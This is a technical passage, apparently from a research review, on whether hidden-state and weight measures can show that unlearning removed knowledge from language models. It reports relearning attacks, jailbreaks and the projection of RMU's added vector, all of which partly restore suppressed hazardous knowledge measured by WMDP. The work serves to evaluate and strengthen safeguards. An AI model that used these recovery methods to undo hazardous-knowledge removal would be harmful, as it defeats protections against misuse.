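They condense PCA shift into one number, the mean PCA distance:

$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|P_i\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{new}}-\bar h_i^{\,\text{orig}}\right)\right\|$$

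Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\bar h_i$ is the average hidden state at layer $i$ over the test inputs, and $P_i$ projects onto the original model's first two principal components.

The mean PCA distance can miss a complete erasure. In the earlier example, a hidden state is (10, 0.1) for "yes" and (10, −0.1) for "no", with equal numbers of each. If unlearning sets the second coordinate to zero in every hidden state, the hidden states no longer contain the answer, but their average is (10, 0) both before and after, so the mean PCA distance is exactly 0.

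PCA similarity can also make a small change look large. If two directions have almost the same variance, a tiny change in the hidden states can swap their order. The new top direction is then at right angles to the old one, and the score falls from 1 to 0.

### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting in two ways. It is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set is largely preserved. It is reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level, and irreversible if a large gap remains.

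| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The model fails at everything, then recovers | The model fails at everything and stays that way |
| Non-catastrophic | The model loses the target, then regains it | The model loses only the target, for good |

A developer wants the bottom right-hand cell. The definitions contain no numerical cut-offs, and Xu and colleagues say precise thresholds are hard to set because they depend on the method and the task. "Irreversible" here means only that one bounded relearning run failed, which is a weaker claim than saying the knowledge was removed.

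### What happened to Yi-6B

A single unlearning request changed little inside the model. Gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 65.4% and 58.2%, depending on the learning rate. PCA similarity stayed close to 1, with slight dips in the shallow and final layers, CKA was nearly 1, and relearning undid most of the change. Xu and colleagues class this as reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting and report a 2–5% loss on the retain set. In their table, however, gradient ascent lowered retain accuracy from 65.5% to between 54.0% and 49.5%, so the label better fits the methods that lowered it less.

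These results fit the conjecture of Reisizadeh and colleagues that existing methods create only an "illusion of forgetting".

After 100 requests with gradient ascent, the outcome depended on the learning rate. Each cell below gives the value after unlearning, then after relearning on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy (78.9% originally) | Retain accuracy (65.5% originally) | Mean PCA distance, forget text |
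|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8%, then 80.8% | 14.4%, then 65.2% | 9.6, then 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1%, then 80.0% | 6.2%, then 65.0% | 11.5, then 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% | 133.2, then 104.6 |

Accuracy after unlearning is very low in all three rows, so it doesn't show which models have forgotten for good. The distances distinguish the model trained at the highest learning rate from the other two before any relearning. Over four random seeds, the 95% interval for the highest rate runs from 60 to 206, while the intervals for the two lower rates both end below 22. CKA similarly recovered after mild unlearning, but at the highest rate it fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there.

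Knowledge was still recoverable when hidden states stayed fairly close to those of the original model, while the model with very large changes had lost its general abilities. That model scored 19.3% on a five-option test of common sense, where guessing gives 20%, and 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its hidden states had moved almost as far on retain text (121) as on forget text (133).

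The pattern also appeared in other models. Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B all fell below 1.5% forget accuracy after gradient ascent at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, and all three regained their original level. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, none rose above 4%.

A standard privacy test was misleading for the ruined model. The test distinguishes forget texts from retain texts using the probabilities the model assigns to their least likely tokens, and a score of 50% is no better than chance. The original model scored 70.8%, while the ruined model scored 26.1% after unlearning and 74.5% after relearning. The score after relearning suggests better recall of the forget set than the original model had, but the ruined model's accuracy on that set was only 2.1%.

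### What came back

A forget accuracy of 80.8% after relearning is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the relearning text was the forget set. Any working model would improve on text it had just been trained on. This may also explain why some models ended up to 4.9 points above their original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning reinforces useful features, but extra training on the test text is a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning the original model on the same text would have tested this explanation.

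Other results are better evidence of suppression. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, unlearning cut the GSM8K score from 39.6% to 0%, and relearning on abstracts and code restored it to 39.9%. That text is unlikely to have taught the model school mathematics in one brief run, so the ability was probably still in the weights. The earlier example of the gate showed a similar recovery, when training on one question brought back the answers to 99 others.

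Xu and colleagues also tried different relearning data on a model whose forget accuracy had fallen to 0% after gradient ascent at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Training on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3%. A full-sized set of retain text restored it to 75.9%, and the same amount of unrelated text restored it to 65.7%. Paraphrases, a jailbreak, five worked examples from the forget set and compressing the weights to four bits each left accuracy at 0.03% or lower. Dingeto's test is whether a capability returns without a change to the weights. By that test, this model would probably count as erased, even though a little fine-tuning restored most of its performance.

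It is less clear how much of the recovered performance is knowledge of the documents in the forget set. A model that regained its general fluency but none of the forgotten text would still predict many tokens correctly. The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set, about the same as the score that unrelated data restored on the forget set. None of the tables includes a model trained without the forget set, so its score is unknown. The experiments clearly show that unlearning suppressed general abilities, but they are weaker evidence about the specific text it was supposed to remove.

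### Distance is a poor guide across methods

The link between distance and recovery becomes much looser once we leave gradient ascent on one model. The appendix reports four more methods, apparently on Yi-6B as well. Besides RMU, they include AltPO, which trains the model to prefer alternative answers, and UnDIAL, which trains it on its own predictions with the target tokens played down. These runs from Xu and colleagues show the problem:

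| Model | Method | Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 31.7 | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Yi-6B | AltPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 31.8 | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Yi-6B | UnDIAL | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 24.7 | 7.9% | 61.3% |
| Yi-6B | RMU | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40.3 | 2.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
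| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |

Gradient ascent and AltPO moved Yi-6B's hidden states by almost the same distance, but only the model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered fully. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version whose hidden states had moved less recovered less. Distances can't be compared across different models, because they are in the raw units of each model's hidden states and aren't adjusted for the size of those states.

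After relearning, the RMU model recovered much of its ability even though its hidden states stayed far from where they had started. Its forget accuracy rose from 2.3% to 45.5% and its retain accuracy from 5.1% to 56.8%, while the distance fell only from 40.3 to 33.4. The distance of about 40 before relearning was therefore not proof that the forgetting would last.

In this table, the learning rate predicts recovery better than the distance does. Every model at 6 × 10⁻⁶ or below returned to at least 77%, and none at 3 × 10⁻⁵ or above got past 62%. The paper lists each relearned model under the same learning rate as its unlearned counterpart, which suggests that the relearning used that rate too. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, fine-tuning itself seems to damage the model. After six requests with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, Yi-6B still had 77.0% forget accuracy. Relearning on the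 forget set lowered that to 61.6% and cut its GSM8K score from 37.8% to 7.3%. Some of the forgetting that looks irreversible may therefore reflect a learning rate too high for relearning to work. Relearning the same models at a lower rate would show how much.

Xu and colleagues' explanation treats unlearning as a small change $E_i$ to the weights of each layer $i$, and expands the change in the output into terms that contain one $E_i$ and terms that multiply several together. When the changes are small enough, the terms with one $E_i$ dominate, and the output can go badly wrong while the hidden states remain mostly intact. When the changes are larger and spread over many layers, the multiplied terms build up and the damage persists. This plausibly explains why higher learning rates do more harm, but it doesn't predict where recovery stops.

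They limit their claim to a fixed protocol, with the same relearning budget and data source. Within those limits, the distance was useful. This doesn't show that drift causes forgetting, because a higher learning rate increases the drift, the damage and the difficulty of repair.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) provides better evidence that an internal measure can predict recovery of forgotten knowledge. It compares checkpoints produced by the same unlearning method, using a measure called J-Access to score how accessible the knowledge remains inside a model before any attack. Within methods, the correlation between this score and later recovery was +0.45 for one version of the measure and +0.71 for another. Across models, a correlation of +0.33 remained after controlling for behavioural measures of forgetting and utility, so an internal measure can add some information to test scores. However,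 J-Access did not identify which facts would return, so it can be used to rank models by risk but not to confirm that a particular fact is gone.

### The one apparent exception

Xu and colleagues found one method, WAGLE, that seemed to reach the desirable fourth cell. It estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and updates only those. They combined it with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set, and ran 50 requests on Yi-6B. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run at a higher learning rate, forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and relearning raised it to 31.5%. Retain accuracy dropped by 9.6 points in the first run and 14.1 in the second, which are large losses for forgetting described as non-catastrophic. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

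Neither run used the forget set for relearning. The first used half the usual amount of text from the retain set, and the second used unrelated text. Ordinary gradient ascent also looks fairly durable under such a test. In the experiment that varied the relearning data, a model that recovered fully when retrained on the forget set reached only 11.2% forget accuracy with 30% of the usual amount of retain text, and 45.2% with 60%. The first WAGLE result is therefore hard to distinguish from that of a reversible method.

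The second result is more impressive, since training on a full amount of unrelated text had raised the gradient-ascent model from 0% to 65.7%. But Xu and colleagues had found in their main experiments that a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and they report no such test for WAGLE. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the "seemingly" is needed because an attacker who wants to recover hazardous knowledge may well have a few documents about it.

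The distances don't explain the exception either. In the first WAGLE run, the hidden states moved by 11.8 on forget text, almost exactly as far as in the gradient-ascent run at 5 × 10⁻⁶, which recovered completely.

### Movement that forgetting does not need

An unlearned model's hidden states can move back toward the original model's without the knowledge returning, which suggests that drift and forgetting are different things. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from several unlearning methods and fine-tuned copies of them to behave more like the original model on ordinary text, while trying to preserve the forgetting. The displacement of the hidden states, measured as a percentage of the original states' size, generally shrank, while the forgetting scores stayed largely the same.

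This experiment is more informative than a correlation because Chen and colleagues changed the drift and observed the effect on forgetting. However, they measured displacement only on text unrelated to the target, and only in directions that matter for the retain set. Their result shows that this collateral movement isn't part of forgetting, but it leaves open whether movement on the forget text is.

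Their test for forgetting also measures only outputs, so a model could pass while keeping the fact in its weights. The test compares the probability of the answer after a question about the target with its probability after a matched question without the target relation. Their own method counts a fact as forgotten once the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged per token, has fallen to half its original value.

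Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at which directions the movement takes. They recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set before unlearning, after it, and after relearning. Unlearning mostly changed the few components with the highest variance. Relearning reversed those changes most readily, often by more than 90%, and left more of the change in the minor components in place. A simplified model of training gives the share of the change that relearning undoes in component $k$ as

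$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has undone 90% of the change in a leading component. In a component with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only about 2%.

Xu and colleagues' mean PCA distance uses only the top two components. When it returns almost to zero after relearning, the hidden states may still differ from the original model's in thousands of smaller directions. Changes in those directions seem to affect how durable the unlearning is. Xiao and colleagues modified existing unlearning methods to target the minor components, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 80% of a forget set and tested them on the other 20%. With their best combination, fine-tuning raised accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 25.9% to 31.6%. Without their modification,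 accuracy rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. The original model scored 57.6%. The modification helped plain RMU only slightly, and accuracy still rose to 53.9% after fine-tuning.

### Movement aimed at the target

A model whose representations have changed a lot on every kind of text is probably just damaged, so some researchers look for changes specific to the forget set. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* describes ERUF, a method that removes what a model knows about a named person or group. ERUF averages the model's activations on prompts about, say, Taylor Swift, subtracts the average on other prompts, and treats the difference as her "signature". A temporary component dampens hidden states along the signature's direction, and further training then builds the resulting behaviour into a small set of added weights.

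In Llama-3.1-8B, the unlearning method ERUF produced 5.9 times as much drift in hidden states on forget prompts as on benign ones. Drift, defined as 1 minus the cosine between the old and new hidden states, was 0.0425 on forget prompts and 0.0072 on benign ones. Both values are small, since a drift of 0.0425 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96. Four competing methods had forget-to-benign drift ratios between 0 and 1.3 and hardly changed the hidden states on either kind of prompt.

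This selectivity makes it unlikely that the model has simply broken down. Its behaviour also changed. Attack prompts that used aliases, clues or other languages recovered information about the subjects 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% after.

But a good suppressor would also produce selective movement. The gate from the earlier example would have an infinite ratio, although it removes nothing. In Xu and colleagues' appendix, RMU at the lowest learning rate moved hidden states 2.5 times as far on forget text as on retain text, and relearning then restored forget accuracy to 79.8%. For UnDIAL at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the ratio was 3.0 and accuracy returned to 79.1%. The second WAGLE run, which resisted relearning on unrelated text, had a ratio of 3.1. These ratios use PCA distance, so they are not on the same scale as the 5.9.

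The ratio also depends on the choice of benign prompts. All eleven ERUF subjects are singers, rappers or bands, but the benign prompts were generic. Tests within the same domain showed that the method could also suppress musicians it was supposed to leave alone, so benign prompts about other musicians would probably have given a lower ratio. The paper presents its results as evidence of weakened representations and says that adversarial fine-tuning might recover more.

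### Looking at the weights instead

Hidden states can't reveal knowledge that a model has stopped using, so another approach is to compare the model's weights before and after unlearning. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called ConceptVectors.

In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors, stored in its weights, to the hidden state. The input determines how strongly each vector contributes. Multiplying one of these vectors by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores shows which tokens it promotes. For one vector in Llama-2-7B-chat, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

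That model has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues used a simple score to discard 30% of them, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a concept, and checked the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed while its answers about other concepts stayed much the same. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 180 in another open model, OLMo-7B.

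Gradient ascent, NPO and other fine-tuning methods made the Llama model's answers about the concept very different from its original ones. The new answers scored between 0.12 and 0.25 against the old on BLEU, a measure of word overlap in which 1 means identical text. Yet the vectors had a cosine of 0.999 with the same vectors before unlearning, and the lists of tokens they promoted were almost unchanged. MEMIT, which edits stored facts directly, lowered the BLEU score to 0.09 or less and changed the vectors more, to cosines of 0.92 and 0.96.

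High similarity between stored vectors is stronger evidence that knowledge remains than high similarity between hidden states. A stored vector doesn't depend on the input, so a gate in front of it can't affect the comparison, and if the vector is virtually unchanged, so is the information it encodes. Hong and colleagues also measured how strongly the vectors contributed to the hidden state. The average fell from 2.50 in the original model to 2.14 after one method and 1.42 after another, and two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1 and 2.1. The same prompts raised the contribution by a similar amount in the original model, so although the increase looks like a prompt undoing suppression, the prompts don't act specifically on what unlearning changed.

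A large change to one of these vectors is much weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone. To set an upper bound for the benchmark, Hong and colleagues damaged only the concept's own vector. Its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.18, but the model's answers about the concept still had a BLEU score of 0.46, and the score for answers about unrelated concepts fell to 0.53. Other weights evidently held much of the knowledge, and the damaged vector also affected answers about other concepts.

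Hong and colleagues chose concepts that have a clear vector of their own, such as Netflix and the Olympic Games, and searched only the MLP layers. They acknowledge that models often spread a concept over many vectors, each of which also serves other concepts. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible may well be stored that way, in which case there might be no single vector to check.

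## Comparing hazardous and benign inputs inside one model

An outside auditor may not have the original model or a reference model that was never trained on the hazardous material, but can still run hazardous and benign prompts through the unlearned model and compare the hidden states.

The argument for reading high similarity as forgetting is that a model with virology knowledge in its weights adds information about the pathogen to the hidden state when it processes a virology question, but not when it processes a gardening question. If hazardous questions now produce the same kind of hidden state as harmless ones, then by this reasoning whatever distinguished them is gone, and the later layers have nothing from which to build a hazardous answer.

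If a hazardous question and a benign one had identical hidden states at every token of some layer, the later layers would give both the same reply, so the argument is correct in this extreme case. But evaluators usually compare groups of questions, checking whether their average hidden states are close or whether a classifier can separate them. Two groups can match perfectly even when every answer can still be read from the hidden states. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state record which option the model is about to choose: (1, 1) for A, (1, −1) for B, (−1, 1) for C and (−1, −1) for D. A model that knows both virology and gardening might well use the same code for both. If each option is right equally often, no classifier could use these coordinates to tell the two groups apart, even though they show the answer to every question.

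Low similarity is no easier to interpret, as the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge shows.

### How RMU sets hazardous text apart

Li and colleagues began with a method called CUT, which was meant to push the hidden states for hazardous inputs toward those of a novice. CUT ran two prompts through the original model, one describing the model as a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and the other as an expert, and subtracted the expert hidden state from the novice one. The WMDP results given earlier for Zephyr come from this version.

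RMU replaced the novice direction with a random one. The developer chooses a layer, draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the training loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}=\left\|h_{\theta}(x_F)-c\,u\right\|^2+\beta\left\|h_{\theta}(x_R)-h_{\theta_0}(x_R)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the hidden state at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original. The first term penalises the distance between the hidden state for hazardous text $x_F$ and the target $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the target's length. The second term penalises any change from the original hidden state for benign text $x_R$. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

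If training reduced both terms to zero, all hazardous text would have the same hidden state at that layer, and benign text would keep its original hidden states. RMU therefore trains the model to represent hazardous text differently from benign text. A successfully trained RMU model would fail a test that treats similarity to benign text as the sign of forgetting, and pass one that treats dissimilarity as the sign. Both results would follow from the loss, so neither would show whether the model had forgotten the knowledge.

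The random vector also makes the hidden states for different hazardous topics similar. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU draws each element of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so none is negative. Two vectors drawn this way have an expected cosine of about $(1/2)^2/(1/3)$, or 0.75. Developers who use separate targets for biology and cybersecurity would therefore push the two subjects toward similar hidden states, even though the subjects have little in common.

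In the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the hidden states at the last token of a hazardous prompt stay close to the original model's until the start of layer 8, where RMU applied its loss. There they abruptly change direction and become much longer. In effect, the model adds a large, meaningless vector when the text is hazardous and otherwise leaves the hidden states almost unchanged.

A vector of this kind can block an answer without erasing it. Suppose a hazardous question has a hidden state $m$ of length 1, and the model adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Each later layer begins by rescaling the hidden state to a standard size, so $m$ reaches it at about a tenth of its former strength. Suppose also that a benign question's hidden state has length 1, is at right angles to the added vector, and had a cosine of 0.5 with $m$. The cosine between the two questions' hidden states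 falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but subtracting the added vector would recover $m$ in full.

Unlearned topics can also leave a detectable trace in a model's outputs. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to distinguish unlearned models from their originals, often with over 90% accuracy. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, however, accuracy was only 54% when the questions were unrelated to the unlearned topic.

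### Removing the added vector

How much lies under the added vector in Zephyr is something an evaluator with both versions of the model can measure. The average difference between their hidden states on hazardous prompts estimates the added direction $\hat u$. Replacing each hidden state $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

removes everything that points along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Zephyr has one added direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and the experiment removes both together.

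Removing them restores about 71% of the score lost to RMU on WMDP's biology questions, and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. The model also writes coherent English again, and its hidden states return most of the way to the original model's. If training had reached its target exactly, removing the added direction would have left a vector of zeros, so much of the original content must have survived.

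This suggests that the added vector is only a shallow part of RMU, hiding knowledge that the model can still use once the vector is removed. A deeper part accounts for the 29% of the biology loss and 55% of the cybersecurity loss that remain without it. In one example, when asked a question that the original model had answered, the repaired model replied fluently that no answer was known.

RMU may reuse components that once helped with hazardous questions, which could explain the deep part. Its training code changes only the vectors that the MLPs add to the hidden state. A neuron that used to add something useful in response to hazardous text would still respond, but would now add part of the meaningless vector. Removing that vector wouldn't restore the useful contribution. Preliminary attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

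The remaining loss is also an uncertain measure of how much knowledge RMU removed, because the estimated direction may miss part of what RMU added and the projection may delete something the model needs. Applying the same projection to the original model would show how much damage the projection does by itself. Brief fine-tuning can also restore WMDP performance in RMU models, so some of the remaining loss is probably due to suppression too.

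Li and colleagues had closed models in mind, where the provider would apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by a customer and before serving the model. An attacker couldn't access the model's hidden states to remove a direction from them, so the shallow part of RMU could still be useful protection, but it doesn't support a claim that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Almost any target will do

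In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later changed RMU's target and found that where a hazardous text's hidden state ends up has little to do with whether the model can answer. In their "addition" variant, the target for a hazardous text is its original hidden state plus a fixed vector $c\,w$, where $w$ has length 1. In their "ablation" variant, the target is the original hidden state with its component along $w$ reduced or removed. For $w$, they tried both a random direction and one that separates true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

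| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% |
| Add a random vector | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| Add the truth vector | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% |
| Ablate a random vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 38.6% |
| Ablate the truth vector | 32.9% | 52.0% | 26.1% |

Adding either vector lowered WMDP accuracy to near chance, and adding the truth vector also raised the TruthfulQA score. In other experiments, Dang and colleagues used the same method to change how the model classified sentiment. A developer can therefore choose where the hidden states of hazardous text end up, and that choice can affect behaviour unrelated to the hazard.

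The addition target shows especially clearly that separation need not mean forgetting, because adding the same vector to every hazardous hidden state preserves every difference between them. If training reached the target exactly, any probe that could recover the answers from that layer before unlearning could still do so after being adjusted for the shift. CKA between the old and new hidden states, computed on hazardous text alone, would be exactly 1 because CKA subtracts the average. Hazardous and benign text would lie far apart and the model would score 25.6% on WMDP, yet that layer would still contain all the information it had before. Real training stops short of the target, so some information may be lost, but the training loss doesn't require this.

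A random vector probably produces gibberish because it corresponds to nothing the model uses. Dang and colleagues prove that a direction drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an absolute cosine above 0.1 is less than three in a billion by their bound. The random vector must stay fixed during training. If it changes at every step, the pushes point in unrelated directions, and the hidden states stay aligned with the original model's.

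Unlearning also doesn't have to make the hidden states longer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* describes Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a multiple of the hidden state's original length. If that multiple were 1, an evaluator who looked only for unusually long vectors would find none, even though the hidden states would point in a completely different direction.

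The result also depends on the layer. RMU doesn't change the weights of the earliest layers, so a comparison there gives exactly the same result as in the original model, which still had the knowledge. Other methods act in much later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states of the same inputs before and after unlearning in five languages. The cosine similarity between the two stays very high for the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and then falls sharply. The study concludes that unlearning mostly leaves the encoding of the sensitive knowledge intact. High similarity alone can't establish this, but an auditor comparing hazardous and benign inputs in those earlier layers would mostly be measuring the original model.

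### When similarity is a sign of knowledge

In the examples so far, hidden states were far apart even though the model still had the knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which hidden states are alike because the model has the relevant knowledge. They used an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what a model had to learn.

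The grammar builds a sequence from the top down. A symbol expands into two lower-level symbols, each of these expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six possible expansions, which Luo and colleagues call synonyms. If symbol P can expand to either "ab" or "cd", both strings mean P. The model receives only the 16 tokens and must infer the hidden symbols from them.

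Luo and colleagues trained small transformers of 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar. They then deleted three of each symbol's six expansions and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the other three. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalize the deleted expansions.

To see whether a model still understood a deleted expansion, Luo and colleagues took a sequence $x$ written entirely with kept rules and changed one expansion to a deleted synonym, giving $Rx$. In the example, they would replace "ab" with "cd". The hidden symbol stays the same, so the correct prediction for the last token does too. They compared the two hidden states at the position just before that token:

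$$q=\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\right]$$

The number of coordinates, $d$, is 512. The hat marks coordinates rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the unaltered sequences. Comparing those sequences with themselves would give exactly 1, so a $q$ close to 1 means the model treats the deleted expansion as equivalent to the kept one.

Most of the sequence is the same in both versions, so a fall in $q$ has to be compared with a baseline. Luo and colleagues obtained one by replacing the hidden symbol with a different one and writing that new symbol out with kept rules. They call the resulting overlap the symbol reference. If $q$ falls to the symbol reference, the model separates "cd" from "ab" as much as it separates two symbols with different meanings.

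### Fast suppression and slow drift

The deleted expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from about one half to nearly zero at all four levels, starting with the lowest. The time this took grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level. When three were kept, the top level therefore took about five times as long as the bottom one.

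During this period $q$ stayed close to 1, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The models also continued to use deleted expansions when reading. Until $q$ began to fall, they could take earlier text written with deleted rules and predict an ending written with kept rules almost as well as possible. When they continued such text themselves, they hardly ever wrote a deleted expansion unless the upper levels left little choice. So a prompt full of forbidden material was not enough to bring back the forbidden behaviour, although the models could still interpret that material.

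If the deleted expansions stand for hazardous content and the kept ones for benign content, the proposed test gives the opposite of the correct answer here. The hidden states are nearly identical because the model still encodes the knowledge that the two expansions mean the same thing, and they become less similar when that knowledge later fades.

Luo and colleagues trace the slow change to random noise in training. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$ if the direction is consistent, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if it keeps changing at random. Moving a distance $D$ therefore takes about $D/\eta$ steps in a consistent direction and about $(D/\eta)^2$ steps in random directions.

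Cutting the learning rate to three-tenths of its usual value should have made suppression take about 3.3 times as long and the loss of representations about 11 times as long. The measured curves fitted both predictions. Another run stopped the training loss from pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, and $q$ fell on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that the hidden states changed because the weights wandered, not because the model was still learning to avoid the deleted rules. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed the fall in $q$, and a strong enough penalty prevented it throughout the run.

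They also retrained the models on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. When retraining began between the fast and slow changes, the rules at the upper three levels came back faster than a randomly initialised network could learn them. When it began after the slow change, only the top level kept this advantage. The rules at the lowest level took longer to return than a new network needed to learn them, even when retraining began while the hidden states were still intact. This was true at every starting point. A new network learns these simple rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one must first undo its suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not always prove removal, at least for simple material. The relearning experiment used a single seed.

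### English and French

The same group repeated the study on natural language with a transformer of about 34 million parameters. They trained the model on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 fine-tuning steps.

Luo and colleagues compared normal sentences with copies in which they had shuffled all but the first and last words. A model that understands French should give a coherent French sentence a different hidden state from a jumble of the same words, so high similarity between the two indicates that the model has lost the language. The similarity for French began to rise only after about 100 steps, and then rose quickly.

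They then retrained the model on both languages. A model that had spent 100 steps on English alone recovered its French almost immediately, but one that had spent 1,000 steps or more needed almost as much training as a model that had never seen French. Luo and colleagues also measured how much better the model predicted a French sentence after a relevant context than after an irrelevant one. By the end of fine-tuning, this benefit had fallen almost to the level of the English-only model. These comparisons with a model never trained on French make the result much stronger than the similarity scores alone would.

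English and Turkish, which differ more in grammar, gave similar results. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing code-writing models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use particular formatting conventions, and in these models the separation appeared only in limited cases. The gap between the two changes was much shorter in natural language than in the artificial grammar. One hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the bilingual model's original training, so representations can start to fade quite soon in a small model.

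None of these models underwent an unlearning method that targets hidden states, as RMU does, so the same schedule may not apply to one that did. The two measures do show that what a change in similarity suggests depends on how a knowledgeable model would represent the pair. A model that knows the grammar gives synonyms nearly the same hidden state, so a loss of similarity suggests forgetting, whereas a model that knows French keeps sentences and jumbles apart, so a gain suggests it. An evaluator needs such an expectation before comparing hazardous and benign inputs, but there is usually no clear one for a hazardous question and an arbitrary harmless one.

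### The map in *Exclusive Unlearning*

*Exclusive Unlearning* attributes its forgetting to the distance between harmful and medical prompts on a map of hidden states. The method trains the model toward giving every token the same probability on text the model itself generated, and uses ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the chosen domain. When an output distribution is close enough to uniform, the system counts the input as forgotten and returns a fixed refusal.

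The map shows the last-token hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to retain medical knowledge. The inputs are 100 harmful prompts, jailbreak versions of them, 100 medical prompts, and 200 general ones from two datasets. Some general questions lie near the medical ones, and many of those the model still answers concern health or biology. In a model trained with conventional unlearning, jailbreak wording appears to move harmful prompts toward the general ones, where some escape forgetting. Consistent with this, jailbreaks succeeded about 21% to 23% of the time against the conventional method and at most 0.3% of the time against Exclusive Unlearning.

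But the map adds little to what we can learn from the outputs. It shows the final layer, and the same decoder turns every final hidden state into token scores, so an input that gives an almost uniform distribution must have a different final hidden state from one that gives a confident medical answer. The model was trained to produce this difference in its outputs, so finding it one step earlier is not independent evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

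The distances on the map are also unreliable. It was drawn with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close together when it squeezes thousands of dimensions into two. For each point $i$, t-SNE gives every other point $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

and arranges the map so that points with large weights end up near each other. The scale $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded the region around the point is. At a distance of $5\sigma_i$ the exponential is about 0.000004, and at $10\sigma_i$ it is about $10^{-22}$. Both are practically zero, so the method has almost no reason to draw the second pair further apart than the first. Because $\sigma_i$ varies, tight and loose clusters can also look equally dense. A t-SNE map can suggest that two groups have different neighbours, but an evaluator who wants to claim that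 they are far apart should measure the distance in the original space.

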